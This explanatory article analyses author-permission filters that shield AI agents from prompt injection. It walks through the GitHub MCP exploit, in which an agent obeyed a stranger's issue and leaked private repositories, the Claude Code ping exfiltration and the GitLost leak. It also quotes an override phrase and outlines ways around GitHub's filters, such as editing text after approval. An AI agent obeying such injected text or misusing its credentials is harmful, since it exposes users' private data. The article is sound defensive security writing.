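# Filtering what an AI agent reads by the permissions of whoever wrote it

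## Why it matters who wrote the text an agent reads

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, in bug reports, comments, emails, chat messages and web pages, and any of that text can change what the agent does next. One defence is an author gate, which is software outside the model that passes a text to the model only if its author holds a required privilege, such as the right to change the code in a repository or a place on a list of approved senders.

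### What an agent consists of

The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. At the start of a task, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it, such as listing the open issues in a repository or sending an email. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. This loop repeats until the task is finished. After a while, most of the context may consist of tool results, which can contain text written by people whom neither the user nor the developer has met.

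Tools that reach outside services need credentials, which are keys or tokens that identify whose request a service is handling. An agent commonly uses its user's own credentials, so the service treats the agent's requests as the user's. The agent's authority is everything its credentials and tools allow it to read or change, and it is often far wider than the task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, explains why this is hard to avoid. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task in everyday language, and the task may change as the work goes on.

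Security engineers call a person, program or account a principal if it can hold permissions and be treated as the source of a statement. The user is a principal, and so is a stranger who comments on the user's project. A file system or code-hosting site keeps principals strictly separate, but an agent's context combines their text in a single sequence.

### One stream of text

A language model processes its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Trusted and untrusted text therefore arrive together in what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls "a single stream of tokens". The harness can put markers around a tool result to show that it is data, but the markers are tokens too, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. Older systems had the same problem and solved it by building the separation into their design. A database that uses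 prepared statements fixes the form of a query before inserting the customer's entry, so the entry can never become a command. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and block anything stored there from running. Language models have no equivalent of either mechanism. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart.

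Even a perfect separation would not solve the problem, because users often want an agent to act on what it finds. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug expects it to take the bug description seriously, including the part about how the program should behave. Web browsers face a similar situation when a page loads a script from elsewhere, and they handle this because the script comes from an explicit address and runs under restrictions. For an agent, the source of an instruction is hard to assess, according to the same paper.

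Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In its September 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads this email along with the others and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about the victims.

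### The GitHub case of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, documents an attack of this kind on GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub offers an official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. An agent can use the server to read files and issues (the bug reports and requests that people attach to a repository) and to open pull requests, which propose changes to the code. The two researchers ran the attack on demonstration repositories, so it shows what could happen rather than recording an actual theft.

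The demonstration account had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Anyone may open an issue on a public GitHub repository, and the attacker only had to post one containing instructions for an agent. Nothing happened until the account's owner, using Claude Desktop with the Claude 4 Opus model, asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent fetched them and followed the instructions in the attacker's issue. It used the owner's credentials to read the private repositories, then put what it found into a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed details of the private projects, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

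GitHub had good reason to grant every request in this chain, because the requests carried the credentials of the account's owner, who may read public issues, open private files and propose changes. GitHub could also distinguish this issue from one by the owner. It had a record of the account that opened the issue, and its permission settings showed that this account had no right to change the repository, but this information did not affect what the agent did. As a result, an attacker who could not change the game directly could direct an agent that was able to change all of it and read the private repositories. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

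Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, and an attentive owner might have stopped the agent at the first private file. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The tools themselves were sound, and neither the model's safety training nor many off-the-shelf injection detectors caught the attack. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching its server, which seems too strong for this attack. A server that withheld issues written by people without write access would have stopped it before the agent read the attacker's text, and GitHub has since introduced filters on that principle. However, such a server also withholds honest bug reports written by strangers.

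As a remedy, Invariant Labs proposed a sample policy that limits an agent to one repository per session and raises an alarm when a call names a second. The agent would still have read the attacker's issue, but it could not have gone on to the private repositories. In a commentary also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the danger to three things that GitHub's server combined: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The one-repository rule cuts off access to private data. An author gate targets exposure to malicious instructions, which matters because an agent confined to one repository can still do harm there if a stranger is directing it.

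### Integrity and confidentiality

In computer security, integrity is about who is allowed to influence a system, and confidentiality is about who is allowed to learn from it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, one of which exploited a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app's Memories feature stores a user's preferences and carries them between conversations. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in that store, and the app would keep following them in later conversations. This was a failure of integrity because an outsider could alter memories that only the user should have been able to shape.

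The same paper describes a breach of confidentiality in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to the `ping` command, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but by mistake it allowed `ping` without approval. To find the other computer's address, `ping` triggers a lookup on the internet, and that lookup carried the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

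The two attacks, like the one on GitHub, involved both kinds of failure. A stranger's text first influenced the agent, and private information then left through whatever channel was available. An author gate addresses the influence but doesn't limit where information may go, so an agent that misunderstands an honest request from a colleague can still publish a salary.

### Author permissions and reader permissions

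Company search tools, and the AI assistants built on them, already filter text by the reader's permissions. When an employee asks an assistant a question, it retrieves only documents that the employee may open. This protects confidentiality, for example by keeping the payroll file out of an answer to someone who has no access to payroll.

An author gate can use the same permission records, but it looks up the text's author rather than the agent's user. In the GitHub case, a filter on reader permissions would have passed everything the agent read, since the account owner was entitled to read both the public issue and the private files. A filter on author permissions would have blocked the issue and let the owner's own files through. The payroll file needs the reader check, because its author may be the head of finance, whom the company trusts completely, and an author gate would then let an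 agent working for a junior employee read it. A company that runs agents over shared documents therefore needs both checks, but a product that advertises "permission-aware" retrieval may well check only the reader's permissions.

Checking who may read a text cannot replace checking who wrote it, and public text is the clearest example. Anyone may read a public issue, a web page or a comment under an article, so a filter based on the reader's permissions never removes them. Strangers can also write most easily in these places.

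### Prompt injection in late 2026

If models ignored injected instructions, it would matter much less who wrote the text they read. They have become much better at this. Willison (2026) reports on a challenge in which people emailed a test agent to try to extract a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails, and all of the about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison takes this as a sign that AI companies' training against such attacks is having an effect.

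The companies' own measurements partly support that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79 per cent of indirect injections (those in third-party content) in internal tests, up from 96.23 per cent. In an outside test, Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks collected from its public competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition explains part of the gap between the internal and external results, because at least one of 15 independent attempts with a 0.21 per cent chance each would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The rest presumably reflects the attacks themselves, which human competitors had devised.

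Anthropic reports a lower attack success rate for Claude Fable 5.1 on a similar Gray Swan benchmark, 0.1 per cent for a single attempt and 1.0 per cent for 15 attempts. Even 0.1 per cent matters when an attack takes only an email, because an attacker who emailed a thousand agents would on average take over one of them.

Fixed collections of known attacks also make a model look safer than it is, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a real attacker can adapt. Its system card therefore includes a test of Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40, and in 57 per cent of all attempts. However, it had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage few real attackers have. Every success also came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which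 a safety classifier diverts some requests; none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Users are still exposed to the weaker model, because the diversion is part of the product. In the same test of Claude Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios, and some of the attacks worked against Opus 5 itself.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs on long tasks and found that greater capability does not by itself make a model resistant. Models rarely refused an injected instruction outright, and filters designed for chat safety did poorly on attacks embedded in an agent's working environment. People also keep developing new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's public competition between late 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI wrote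 in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

AI companies have responded by adding defences outside the model. Anthropic uses probes to check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. The probes cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from 57 to 13 per cent of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In a separate test of web browsing, the probes and classifier together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 environments. That test was easier because its attacks had been developed against an older model and did not adapt.

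A probe has to recognise an attack by its content, and this is getting harder. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, rather than crude commands to ignore all previous instructions. For example, a colleague and an attacker could use exactly the same words to ask an agent to add some background about the maintainer to a project's documentation. The only difference may be which account posted the request, which GitHub, for example, records.

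## The rule, and the argument for trusting privileged authors

### The rule

An author gate works on items, such as a comment, an issue or an email, each with one author. It uses the author's privileges to give each item an integrity level, a rank for how far the system trusts its source. Write a(i) for the author of item i, and P(a(i)) for everything that author may do. The integrity level is then

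L(i) = f(P(a(i)))

where f is a rule that the operator fixes in advance. An agent with minimum level m receives the items for which L(i) ≥ m, and no others.

The formula does not use the item's wording, and the model has no part in the decision. A standing instruction to ignore comments from strangers is therefore not an author gate, because the model still reads the comments and may follow them.

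The simplest gate has two levels, 1 for authors with write access and 0 for everyone else, and sets m to 1. GitHub uses a longer scale in Agentic Workflows, a service that automatically runs agents on a repository from a team's plain-language instructions. Three of the levels GitHub documents are enough for an example: "approved" (2), "unapproved" (1) and "none" (0).

Suppose a company keeps a calendar program in a public repository. Cy, a stranger to the project, opens an issue to report that the program crashes when an event has no end time. Cy also suggests adding an instruction to the installation guide to install a certain helper package until the crash is fixed. Ben, who has contributed code before, comments with a three-line fix. Ana belongs to the organisation that owns the repository and has write access. She quotes Cy's sentence about the helper package and adds, "Ignore the previous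 instructions about testing and run only the date tests." A dependency-update bot, which keeps the project's outside libraries current, opens a pull request to move to a newer date library.

On GitHub's scale, Ana's comment has level 2 because she is a member. The bot's pull request also has level 2 if GitHub trusts the bot, as it does Dependabot. Ben's comment has level 1 and Cy's issue has level 0. With m at 2, the agent receives only Ana's comment and the bot's pull request. Lowering m to 1 adds Ben's comment with the fix, and lowering it to 0 also adds Cy's issue.

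Ben's level doesn't quite fit the formula. GitHub ranks him above Cy because he has contributed to the project before, but those contributions don't allow him to change the repository, and in this example he has the same permissions as Cy.

### Starting a run, admitting text and judging wording

An author gate handles context admission, the decision about whose text the agent may read once a run has started. Trigger authorization is the decision about who may start a run. A wording filter looks for text that resembles an attack, whoever wrote it. All three can be in force at once, and they give different answers about the calendar thread:

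| Text | Author may start a run | Author gate at m = 2 admits the text | Wording filter passes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cy's issue | No | No | Yes |
| Ben's comment | No | No | Yes |
| Ana's comment | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bot's pull request | No | Yes | Yes |

According to GitHub, only people with write access or a higher role can start an agentic workflow by default, and a team has to list any bot that may do so. The bot's text can therefore enter a run that the bot could not have started. The crude wording filter in the table searches for phrases typical of prompt injection. It blocks Ana's harmless remark about testing but passes Cy's polite suggestion, although the helper package could be malware.

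Products often restrict who can start a run more tightly than whose text the agent reads. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its *Access control and allowlists* treats trigger authorization and context visibility as "two separate concepts", each with its own settings. By default, the assistant receives all supplemental context (the quotes, thread history and forwarded messages around the triggering message), whoever wrote it. If a permitted person replies to a stranger's message, that message can therefore reach the model even though the allowlist bars the stranger from starting the assistant.

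Since August 2025, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works on programming tasks in the background, has responded to a pull request comment only if the comment mentions it by name and comes from someone with write access (*Copilot coding agent*, 2025). Reviewers can leave notes for each other without the agent treating them as commands. But the rule about who can call the agent does not by itself determine which other comments the agent reads once called.

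Some runs start on a schedule or in response to an event, so trigger authorization has no person to check, even though the repository may already contain a stranger's issue. GitHub avoids this problem for Copilot by allowing these automatic runs only in private and internal repositories.

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, argues for judging authors as well as wording. Its *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls content filtering a "cat-and-mouse game". Attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text. Maintainers can respond with stricter filters, but eventually the false alarms make the system unusable. Rewording an issue does not get it past a filter that checks the author's permissions, because it still comes from the same account.

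Agentic Workflows keeps both kinds of check. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes role checks before a run, software that cleans up user-written text before the agent receives it, and a second AI agent that inspects the first one's output for leaked secrets and malicious code before anything takes effect. An author gate would let through a harmful change that Ana requested, but this inspection could catch it.

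### GitHub's "authorized users" principle

*How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (GitHub, November 2025) sets out the rules GitHub applies to all the agents it hosts. One of them is that "agents gather context only from authorized users". The Copilot coding agent applies this rule through an author gate with two levels. Only users with write access can assign the agent to an issue (trigger authorization). As an additional control, meant especially for public repositories, the agent reads only issue comments from users with write access.

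The rule as GitHub states it covers comments but not the issue itself. The same post describes a stranger who hides instructions in an issue using invisible characters, and a maintainer who assigns Copilot to the issue without seeing them. GitHub tries to remove invisible text before the agent receives the issue, but leaves the stranger's visible text in, so that the maintainer and the agent see the same words.

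GitHub asks in the post whether the order in such a case came from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it to the agent. Its other rules suggest the latter, since GitHub attributes the agent's work to whoever started the run. Assigning the agent is in effect an endorsement, an act by a trusted person that raises the integrity level of someone else's text.

If Ana assigns Copilot to Cy's issue, the agent reads Ana's comment and the helper package suggestion from Cy, a stranger, but not the more useful fix from Ben, a known contributor. This is defensible if Ana read the issue carefully before assigning it, but much less so if she is assigning twenty issues in a row.

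### Five premises

The argument for an author gate is that if an agent reads only privileged authors, the only people who can steer it are people who could already do the same things themselves. GitHub's and OpenClaw's documents do not spell this out step by step, but it needs four premises about safety and a fifth about usefulness:

1. The system knows who wrote the item.
2. The author holds the required privilege now.
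3. The words in the item are the author's own.
4. An admitted author gains no power through the agent that they lack already.
5. The agent does not need the excluded text for its task.

Any of these premises can fail in the calendar thread. Someone may have stolen Ana's account, contrary to premise 1, or she may have left the company since she posted, contrary to premise 2. Premise 3 is false once she quotes Cy, because the sentence about the helper package then belongs to a level-2 item. Premise 5 looks doubtful because at m = 2 the agent receives neither the description of the crash nor Ben's fix.

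Premise 4 is about the agent, and an operator can test it before the first run by comparing two lists of permissions.

### When an author gains power through the agent

Write A for the agent's authority. Premise 4 holds if

A ⊆ P(p) for every admitted author p

that is, if each admitted author may personally do everything the agent may do. One admitted author who falls short is enough to break it.

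Suppose the company also has a private repository, billing, which Ana has no permission to read. The relevant permissions are:

- P(Ana) = P(bot) = {read calendar, comment on calendar, change calendar}
- P(Ben) = P(Cy) = {read calendar, comment on calendar}

The first agent is confined to the calendar repository, with A = {read calendar, change calendar}. At m = 2, only Ana and the bot can reach the agent, and each has both permissions in A. If Ana writes a malicious comment and the agent obeys, it makes a change she could have made by hand. Lowering m to 1 breaks the condition, because Ben could then change the calendar program through the agent.

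An administrator sets up the second agent to answer questions and gives it a token that can read the whole organisation, so A = {read calendar, comment on calendar, read billing}. This agent cannot change any code, but Ana can write a comment asking how the billing code handles dates, and the agent can post the answer in public. She has then gained the power to read billing, even though the gate worked as designed. The administrator can restore premise 4 by removing the token's access to billing, or by admitting only authors who may read both repositories.

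A third agent can only read the calendar repository and comment there. Cy can already do both, so premise 4 holds even at m = 0, which admits every stranger. The right minimum level therefore depends on the agent's authority. GitHub likewise recommends "approved" or the stricter "merged" for workflows that apply changes, and suggests "none" for tasks such as spam detection, provided that nobody applies the output without review.

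The Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, resembles the confined agent. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it can reach only the repository where it is creating a pull request, and can push to only one branch, which cannot be the default. It has no access to the organisation's general store of secrets for automated jobs. Anyone with write access can normally do everything the agent can. However, Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* notes that customers can widen the agent's scope by connecting tools through MCP. Each new connection adds something to A, so the comparison has to be made again.

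A case from July 2026 resembles the agent with the wide token. Levi's *GitLost* describes a test by Noma Security of an agentic workflow that could read an organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers posted an issue in a public repository. A GitHub automation assigned the issue, which started the agent, so the researchers needed no permission to start it themselves. The agent then published the contents of a file from a private repository in a public comment.

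A gate that required membership would have blocked this issue if it came from an outsider, but admitted it from a member who had no access to the private repository. GitHub Next acknowledges that its filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories, because Agentic Workflows tracks where private data came from but doesn't yet block its release. A team can restrict which repositories the agent reads, but if it sets only a minimum level, the agent may read every repository its token can access.

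Limits on writing don't close this gap either. Agentic Workflows gives its agents read-only permissions by default and makes changes through separate jobs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that these protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. Even where the protections apply in full, they still let the agent read, which is the power Ana gained from the agent with the wide token.

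Comparing lists of permissions can also miss actions that require two people. Many teams require a second person to approve every change, so Ana may write code and approve a colleague's code, but may not put her own into the product alone. She could get around this rule if she could ask an agent for a change and then approve it herself. Microsoft reports that Copilot blocks this, since the person who requested a pull request cannot approve it. But if a colleague starts the run and Ana's comment shapes the change, she could presumably still approve it. The record would also attribute the work to the colleague and the agent, which gives Ana some cover she would not have had if she had written the code herself.

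Personal assistants rarely satisfy premise 4. OpenClaw can run commands on its owner's computer, read files and send messages, but friends and flatmates on the allowlist can't do these things on that computer themselves. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an assistant with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". The document describes this as acceptable for teammates who already trust each other, and tells operators to set up separate installations for people who don't.

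OpenClaw advises that a company team may share one assistant if it serves only business purposes and runs on its own machine, with no one's personal accounts signed in. Dedicated accounts bring A closer to what every member of the team may do anyway. Keeping each member's conversation separate protects their privacy from one another, but it doesn't bring A any closer, because they all still steer the same set of permissions.

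### Privilege as a proxy for good intent

If premise 4 holds, the argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, because a malicious Ana could do the same damage without the agent. If the premise fails, the operator is relying on every admitted author not to use the extra power the agent gives them, and so has to treat their privileges as evidence of good intent.

An author's permissions are reasonable evidence that the author can be trusted. Maintainers usually give write access to people whose work they have seen. An employee who plants an attack under her own name also risks her job, while a stranger with a week-old account has little to lose.

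But a privilege reflects an earlier decision, made for another purpose. The company gave Ana write access so that she could fix the calendar program, not because anyone had decided to trust her comments as instructions to software that can read billing. A contractor may get the same access on their first day, before anyone has seen their work, and a bot gets it because its job requires it. Ana may also mean well and still be wrong about the date tests.

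GitHub Next concedes that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still rank the attacker's comments as approved. GitHub Next relies on other defenses to contain the damage, including a network firewall and limits on what the agent can send out.

OpenClaw similarly recommends first deciding who can talk to the assistant, then limiting where it can act, and assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model. The limits matter most when the judgement about people is wrong. Someone who steals Ana's account can already damage the calendar program, and the agent confined to that repository doesn't let the thief do anything more. The agent with the organisation-wide token lets the thief read billing too.

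## Filtering by author in software repositories

GitHub has built several filters that use its existing records of accounts and permissions to screen content by author. They differ mainly in how finely they rank authors and whether a maintainer can make exceptions.

### Gates with two levels

The Copilot cloud agent's rule on comments is the simplest of these gates. Microsoft says the agent ignores comments from people without write permission. A copy of GitHub's documentation, *risks and mitigations*, states more precisely that such comments are "never presented to the agent". If Ana wants Copilot to use Ben's three-line fix for the calendar program, the obvious way is to repeat it in her own comment.

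In December 2025, GitHub added a similar gate, called lockdown mode, to its MCP server, which Invariant Labs had used in its attack seven months earlier. When an operator turns it on, the server passes on text from a public repository only if the author has push access, the right to upload changes. Private repositories are unaffected. Because the gate is in the server, it works for any agent that connects through it, whereas Copilot's rule protects only Copilot.

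The server handles text from people without push access differently depending on which tool the agent calls. If the agent requests a single issue or pull request that such a person wrote, the server returns an error. If it requests an issue's comments or sub-issues, or a pull request's comments or reviews, the server leaves out those people's entries and returns the rest. In the calendar thread, a request for Cy's issue fails, and a request for the comments returns only Ana's.

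The error at least lets the agent report that it could not read something, but a shortened list doesn't show that anything is missing. An agent searching the comments for a proposed fix would conclude that nobody has offered one, even though Ben has.

GitHub's announcement names seven operations that lockdown mode affects, and listing a repository's open issues is not one of them. This omission matters because the Invariant Labs attack began when the user asked the agent to look at the open issues. In its documentation of lockdown mode for Agentic Workflows, GitHub describes the filter as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions in general. The announcement's list may be incomplete, but an operator who relies on lockdown mode should test the listing operation.

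By default, the server also removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden passages in code blocks, whoever wrote the text. Lockdown mode is optional, so a server with default settings still passes all of a stranger's visible text to the agent.

Lockdown mode also protects against large volumes of spam. An attacker can fill the agent's context or use up the project's credits by posting hundreds of issues, none of which needs to contain a suspicious phrase. Agentic Workflows also supports the mode. A workflow that requires it stops with an error if nobody has supplied a suitable access token, which is safer than running without the filter.

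GitHub advises turning lockdown mode off for jobs that need everyone's text, such as sorting new issues or detecting spam, provided those jobs have other controls. It also lists drafting implementation plans from issues, which seems riskier than the rest because an agent drafting a plan from Cy's issue could recommend the helper package to whoever carries out the plan.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's automation system, offers an allowlist of usernames whose comments the agent may read. A project can use the list to let the agent read a person's comments without giving that person the right to change the code. But someone has to maintain the list, and people who leave the project stay on it until someone removes them.

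### Five levels instead of two

In *Under the hood*, a March 2026 post on the security design of Agentic Workflows, GitHub promised further controls based on an author's role and on whether a repository is public. GitHub now offers these as integrity filtering. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that Agentic Workflows left preview on 28 October and is open to every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan.

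The reference documentation from GitHub defines five levels. The numbers continue the scale used for the calendar example.

| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
| merged (3) | Merged pull requests and all commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved (2) | Items by the repository's owner, members of its organisation and collaborators; pull requests from a branch within a public repository; everything in a private repository; items by trusted bots and named trusted users |
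| unapproved (1) | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| none (0) | Items by everyone else, including people with no history on GitHub |
| blocked | Items by users on the workflow's block list |

The default branch is the main line of the code, and a commit is one recorded change to it. A team can choose any of the first four levels as its minimum. An item at "blocked" never gets through, even when the minimum is "none".

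For most items, the level depends on the author association, GitHub's label for the author's relationship to the repository. Lockdown mode checks for push access instead. An organisation member without push access to a repository therefore still ranks as "approved" by author association, but lockdown mode would withhold their comments.

According to another version of GitHub's documentation, the level "unapproved" includes first-time contributors as well as people whose code the project has merged. An attacker may therefore reach this level by submitting a first contribution, before any maintainer accepts it.

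If a team sets no minimum, GitHub applies "approved" to public repositories and no filter to private and internal ones. Setting the minimum to "approved" in a private repository changes little, because everything there already has that level. GitHub in effect treats access to a private repository as sufficient evidence of trust. That may suit a small company whose employees all know each other, but access is weaker evidence where contractors, customers and interns share the repository.

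### From tool call to shortened answer

Suppose an agent asks for the comments on Cy's issue. The request goes to the gateway, a program that runs in a separate container from the agent. The gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials, so the agent never has the GitHub token.

GitHub's server returns all the comments. A component that understands GitHub's data then assigns each comment a level based on its author and other recorded facts. The gateway removes comments below the workflow's minimum level and forwards the rest to the model, with no notice that any are missing.

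The gateway logs each removal with the tool the agent called, the author's username and association, and the reason. The run summary shows the number of removals. GitHub Next suggests that teams start with a minimum of "approved", read the log, and adjust the minimum if the agent needs to see more or less.

The log is more useful for tuning a workflow than for catching a mistake before it reaches the user. If an agent tells a user that nobody has reported a crash, a maintainer can learn from the log that the gateway removed Cy's report, but only after the user has received the wrong answer.

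### The calendar thread at four minimum levels

At the start of the calendar example, nobody has merged, labelled or reacted to anything. The filter then gives these results:

| Minimum level | Cy's issue (0) | Ben's comment (1) | Ana's comment (2) | Bot's pull request (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| merged (3) | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| approved (2) | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
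| unapproved (1) | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| none (0) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

At the "merged" setting, the agent sees none of the discussion, only what the project has already accepted. If Ana merges the bot's pull request, it rises to 3 and passes the filter at every setting, while her own comment stays at 2.

GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review or restructure code. That makes sense for restructuring, where the agent can work from the existing program. But a reviewing agent has to read an unmerged pull request, which the gateway would withhold at this setting. The agent would have to get the proposed change some other way, such as from a copy of the files on the machine.

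GitHub's advice on triage, the sorting and labelling of new issues, is inconsistent. GitHub Next's sample triage workflow uses "approved", but the same post later suggests "unapproved" for triage agents. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, also recommends "unapproved" for agents that classify text without acting on it. The documentation's prose description of the levels mentions triage bots under "none".

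For the calendar project, only "none" would work, because every higher setting hides Cy's crash report, which is the kind of item a triage agent exists to sort. A team can accept the risk of "none" if the agent can only suggest a label from a fixed list, but should be more reluctant if it can also close issues or write replies.

### Exceptions and their order

Maintainers can override the basic level for a person or a single item. A workflow can list blocked users, trusted users, approval labels and refusal labels. An organisation can also keep these lists centrally, so its security team can block an account in every workflow.

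Write b for the level that follows from an item's author, its merge status and the repository's visibility. According to the reference documentation, the gateway applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is a blocked user, the level is "blocked".
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is "none".
3. If the author is a trusted user, the level is max(b, approved).
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is max(b, approved).
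5. Otherwise, the level is b.

Because rules 3 and 4 take the maximum, an approval never lowers an item already at "merged". If Ana puts an approval label on Cy's issue, its level becomes max(0, 2) = 2, and an agent with the minimum "approved" can read it. If a colleague then adds a refusal label, rule 2 applies first and the issue drops back to 0.

A refusal label lowers an item's level only to "none", so agents with that minimum can still read the item. For example, GitHub's sample configuration includes a refusal label called "do-not-automate", but a spam detector with the minimum "none" would still read an issue with that label, whatever the maintainer intended. Only the block list excludes text at that setting, and it excludes everything a blocked person has written.

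GitHub Next's announcement gives a different order. The level starts from the author association, then rises for trusted users and bots, approval labels, and endorsement reactions (emoji such as a thumbs-up from a maintainer). A disapproval reaction can then lower it, and finally the block list overrides everything else.

The announcement does not mention refusal labels. The reference documentation includes them but leaves reactions out of its order of precedence, describing them separately as a feature that a workflow has to turn on. In both versions, the block list overrides everything else, and one maintainer's objection overrides another's approval. Neither version covers an issue that has both a refusal label and a thumbs-up. The label presumably takes precedence, since the reference documentation states that refusal always overrides promotion.

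The documents also differ on what a thumbs-down does. In the announcement, it caps the item's level at a value the team chooses, while in the reference documentation, it sets the level to that value. The result is the same with the default value, "none", but the reference documentation also has an example that uses "unapproved", which is level 1. Suppose a maintainer using that configuration gives a thumbs-down to a comment by Cy, a stranger, which starts at 0. A cap would leave the comment at 0, but setting the level would raise it to 1, so the maintainer's disapproval would make the comment more trusted. GitHub almost certainly intends a cap, but a team that changes the default should check.

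### What an endorsement covers

Without these exceptions, a maintainer would have to let the agent read either everything strangers write or none of it. An endorsement lets a maintainer admit one useful item, but it can also admit content the maintainer didn't mean to approve.

Listing Ben as a trusted user covers everything he writes from then on, including comments nobody has read yet. An approval label covers only one issue or pull request, but it would not help with Ben's fix because GitHub has no labels for individual comments. A reaction can be added to a comment. By default, it counts only if the person who gives it ranks as "approved" or higher, so Cy cannot use one to promote Ben's comment or Cy's own.

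The default endorsement reactions are the thumbs-up and the heart, which people already use to say thank you or to agree with a complaint. Once a team turns the feature on, Ana's thumbs-up for a helpful bug report also admits the report to the agent's context, even if she only meant to thank Cy and paid no attention to the helper package. GitHub allows any of its eight reactions to serve as an endorsement, so a team could avoid this by choosing one its members rarely use, such as the rocket or the eyes.

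The documented rule for labels checks only that the label is present, while the rule for reactions also checks who added the reaction. The value of an approval label therefore depends on who, or what, can add labels. One of GitHub Next's sample approval labels is "triaged". If a triage agent reads strangers' issues and may add that label, a stranger could write an issue that gets the agent to add it. Every agent whose minimum is "approved" could then read the issue, even though no person had looked at it. A team can prevent this by keeping its approval labels off the list of labels that an agent may add.

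Merging has the strongest effect, since it raises an outsider's pull request to the top level. Suppose Cy submits a correct fix for the crash and mentions the helper package in the description. Ana reads the code, tests it and merges the pull request without paying much attention to the description. The pull request now has level 3, while Ana's comments have level 2. An agent that accepts only merged material can read Cy's recommendation but not a warning Ana posts under the original issue.

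GitHub Next justifies the ranking by arguing that an immutable commit that a maintainer has merged deserves more trust than a comment. This is convincing for the code, because someone had to accept it into the product. But the documentation gives the level to the whole pull request, including the description, which reviewers have much less reason to examine because it never runs. An agent reads both the code and the description as text. Even within the code, a reviewer who checks that a program works may skim the code comments, since they don't affect how it runs.

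Text can also change after a maintainer has approved it. GitHub lets people edit their own issues and comments, so Cy could post a harmless report, wait for Ana's approval label and then add the sentence about the helper package. Neither GitHub's reference documentation nor GitHub Next's announcement mentions edits. The published rules check whether an item has a label, not whether its text has changed since the maintainer read it. If the gateway does no more than that, it would treat Cy's new sentence as approved.

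Commits don't have this problem, because changing a commit's content produces a new commit with a different identifier. GitHub could give issues similar protection by tying each endorsement to a hash of the text, or by removing approval labels whenever the author edits the issue. Until the documentation clarifies how such edits are handled, a cautious team could have a person check for them just before an agent starts work on an outsider's issue.

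### Text that arrives before the agent starts

GitHub Next says that a future version of the filter will block leaks between repositories. It also says that the filter trusts a maintainer's account even if someone has stolen it, and that limit remains.

A team can put a compromised account on the block list, which GitHub's documentation gives as one of the list's uses. But many workflows run preparatory steps before the agent starts, such as a script that collects recent issues into a file. A separate filter covers these steps, and it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, not the block list, the trusted users or either kind of label.

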